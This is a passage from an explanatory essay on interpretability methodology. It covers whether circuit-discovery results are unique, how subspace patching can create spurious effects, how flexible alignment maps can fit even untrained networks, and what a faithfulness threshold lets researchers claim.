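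Circuits for the same band had an average index of 0.39 across repeated runs, which already weakens that conclusion. The study then added the edges found in only one condition's circuit to the edges common to all five. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own condition. The study uses the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure without a matching difference in what they do.

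In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This shared core probably explains how such different circuits can all be necessary, since removing any one of them also removes most of the core. But the result depends heavily on how "shared" is defined. Edges found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the performance, with the lowest figure in the largest model.

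A more lenient evaluation would have hidden that difference. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has a selected one, including edges that ACDC rejected. For the edges found in all five conditions, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. So a faithfulness cutoff of 80% means little unless the researcher says which edges stayed intact.

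The specialised edges showed a small sign of real specialisation, helping their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The study attributes this advantage to resampling ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. That evidence is weak because the three largest models were close to chance under zero ablation, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was not significant, but at about 5 to 7 points it was larger than under resampling ablation.

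Interchange interventions gave a clearer result, but it may not distinguish between explanations of how the models found the answer. In the four larger models, copying activations between prompts made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. This figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was in the last quarter of each model. By then, the activations may already contain the answer, so swapping them would change the output however the model had found it.

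The best support for the study's method comes from a positive control in which two mechanisms really were different. The researchers trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating MLP layers damaged only the recall.

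The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests on those six models. Circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use separate components. They might still miss a subtler difference, and the researchers estimate that the copying experiment could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points.

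A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement found similar transfer between bands. Together, these results are good evidence that a single ACDC run does not identify a unique list of edges. They are weaker evidence that there is only one mechanism, because two redundant mechanisms could also produce circuits that work equally well on every band. According to the study, its results are consistent with such redundancy but do not establish it.

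### A patch that creates the effect it measures

An intervention can also make a candidate appear to work when the network doesn't normally use it, which undermines step 3. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component.

To patch along a direction **v** of length one, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along **v**:

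patched = *b* + (**v** · *a* − **v** · *b*)**v**

Here *b* is the activation in the current run and *a* is the activation in the run that supplies the new value. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the two runs use different prompts. The first activation is −1 in the current run and 1 in the other, but it has no effect on later layers. The second affects the output, but it is 0 in both runs. So *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0).

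Patching the first activation alone gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged because nothing reads that activation. Patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the diagonal, **v** = (1, 1)/√2, gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, and the output changes. The value along the diagonal direction differs between the prompts because of the first activation, and it affects the output because of the second. The direction therefore passes a test of both correlation and causal effect, although the layer normally contributes nothing to the answer.

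Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for directions whose patching changes the output as intended, regardless of how they produce the change. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues identified. Makelov and colleagues argue that similar directions probably exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

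Raising the cutoff on the effect would not exclude these directions, because the effect is real and can be large. A more useful check is to patch the whole layer as well. In the example, replacing *b* with *a* changes nothing, so a large effect from one direction is suspicious. This check isn't conclusive, because a layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. They also describe another direction for the same task, in the stream of activations that connects the layers, that remained credible when they traced how the model uses it.

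In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search. According to Méloux and colleagues, they argued in part that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the purpose is control, since the diagonal patch changes the output as intended, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

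### Maps that can fit any network

Distributed alignment search normally looks for straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction. The researchers use an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates between runs, and then convert the result back. The map has to be reversible but can otherwise be as complicated as the researcher likes.

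They prove that, under five assumptions, some map gives any algorithm for a task a perfect IIA on any network:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

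Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify which input produced an activation, and the third lets it select an activation that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore work like a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't show that a researcher could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

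Networks with random weights don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the evidence about them comes from experiments. On a version of the Mary and John task, flexible maps reached 100% IIA on held-out prompts in untrained Pythia models. The tested algorithm stores only the order of the names. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, flexible maps reached over 80% before training. The maps had probably learned to perform much of the computation.

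Sutter and colleagues did not succeed with every algorithm. In the small network, an algorithm that stores the first input scored about 50% with every kind of map, and they suspect that their flexible map was too small.

A cutoff on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is meaningless without a limit on the alignment map. In Pythia-410M, a flexible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would reveal this difference between the maps, because a candidate can't beat a baseline that already scores 100%.

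But restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores the concept linearly, so a concept stored in another form could fail the test. The paper's title refers to this dilemma. A linear map is no guarantee either, since the diagonal patch above is linear.

### What a passing score entitles a researcher to claim

Researchers disagree about what to do when several explanations pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the network with two copying units, ordinary faithfulness would justify saying that either unit is sufficient, but not that A is the mechanism. On this view, a threshold defines a set of acceptable explanations, and that set should be wider when the scores are more uncertain. If two circuits score 0.91 and 0.89 with a margin of error of 0.03, a cutoff of 0.90 should not be used to choose between them.

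This is hard in a large model, where researchers can't find every circuit that passes. They can repeat the search with different data and settings and report how often each edge appears, as the phantom specialization study recommends. That shows how much the results vary, but all the runs could miss the same alternative.

Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm that researchers should try to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this view makes identifiability more important, because the evidence has to single out the true algorithm. A passing score is then only a reason to keep a candidate. The next step is to find an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs, such as forcing B to 1. Raising the cutoff on the original test does not help if all the candidates score perfectly.

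A third response is to treat the threshold as a minimum standard and choose the simplest explanation that meets it, measured by size or some other criterion. This works best for ruling out explanations with needless parts, and it is a sensible reason to prefer a linear map to one with eight layers. But it can't break the tie between A and B, and it would reject the circuit containing both, even though only that circuit predicts every intervention correctly. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

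If the purpose is practical, uniqueness may not matter. Someone who wants to stop a model from revealing personal data can accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. The threshold should apply to the outcome, such as how many leaks remain, and depend on how harmful a failure would be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that usefulness must also be tested against a null baseline. In Seth and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, for example, random components did as well as the ones a circuit method selected.

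The paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. A lenient cutoff makes sense there, since a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it, while a good lead that is missed may never come up again. A researcher might follow up the 50 highest-scoring neurons without claiming that any of them represents the concept. If the researcher does make that claim, the exemption ends, and the claim needs new data, a cutoff fixed in advance, and a test that the most plausible alternatives would fail.
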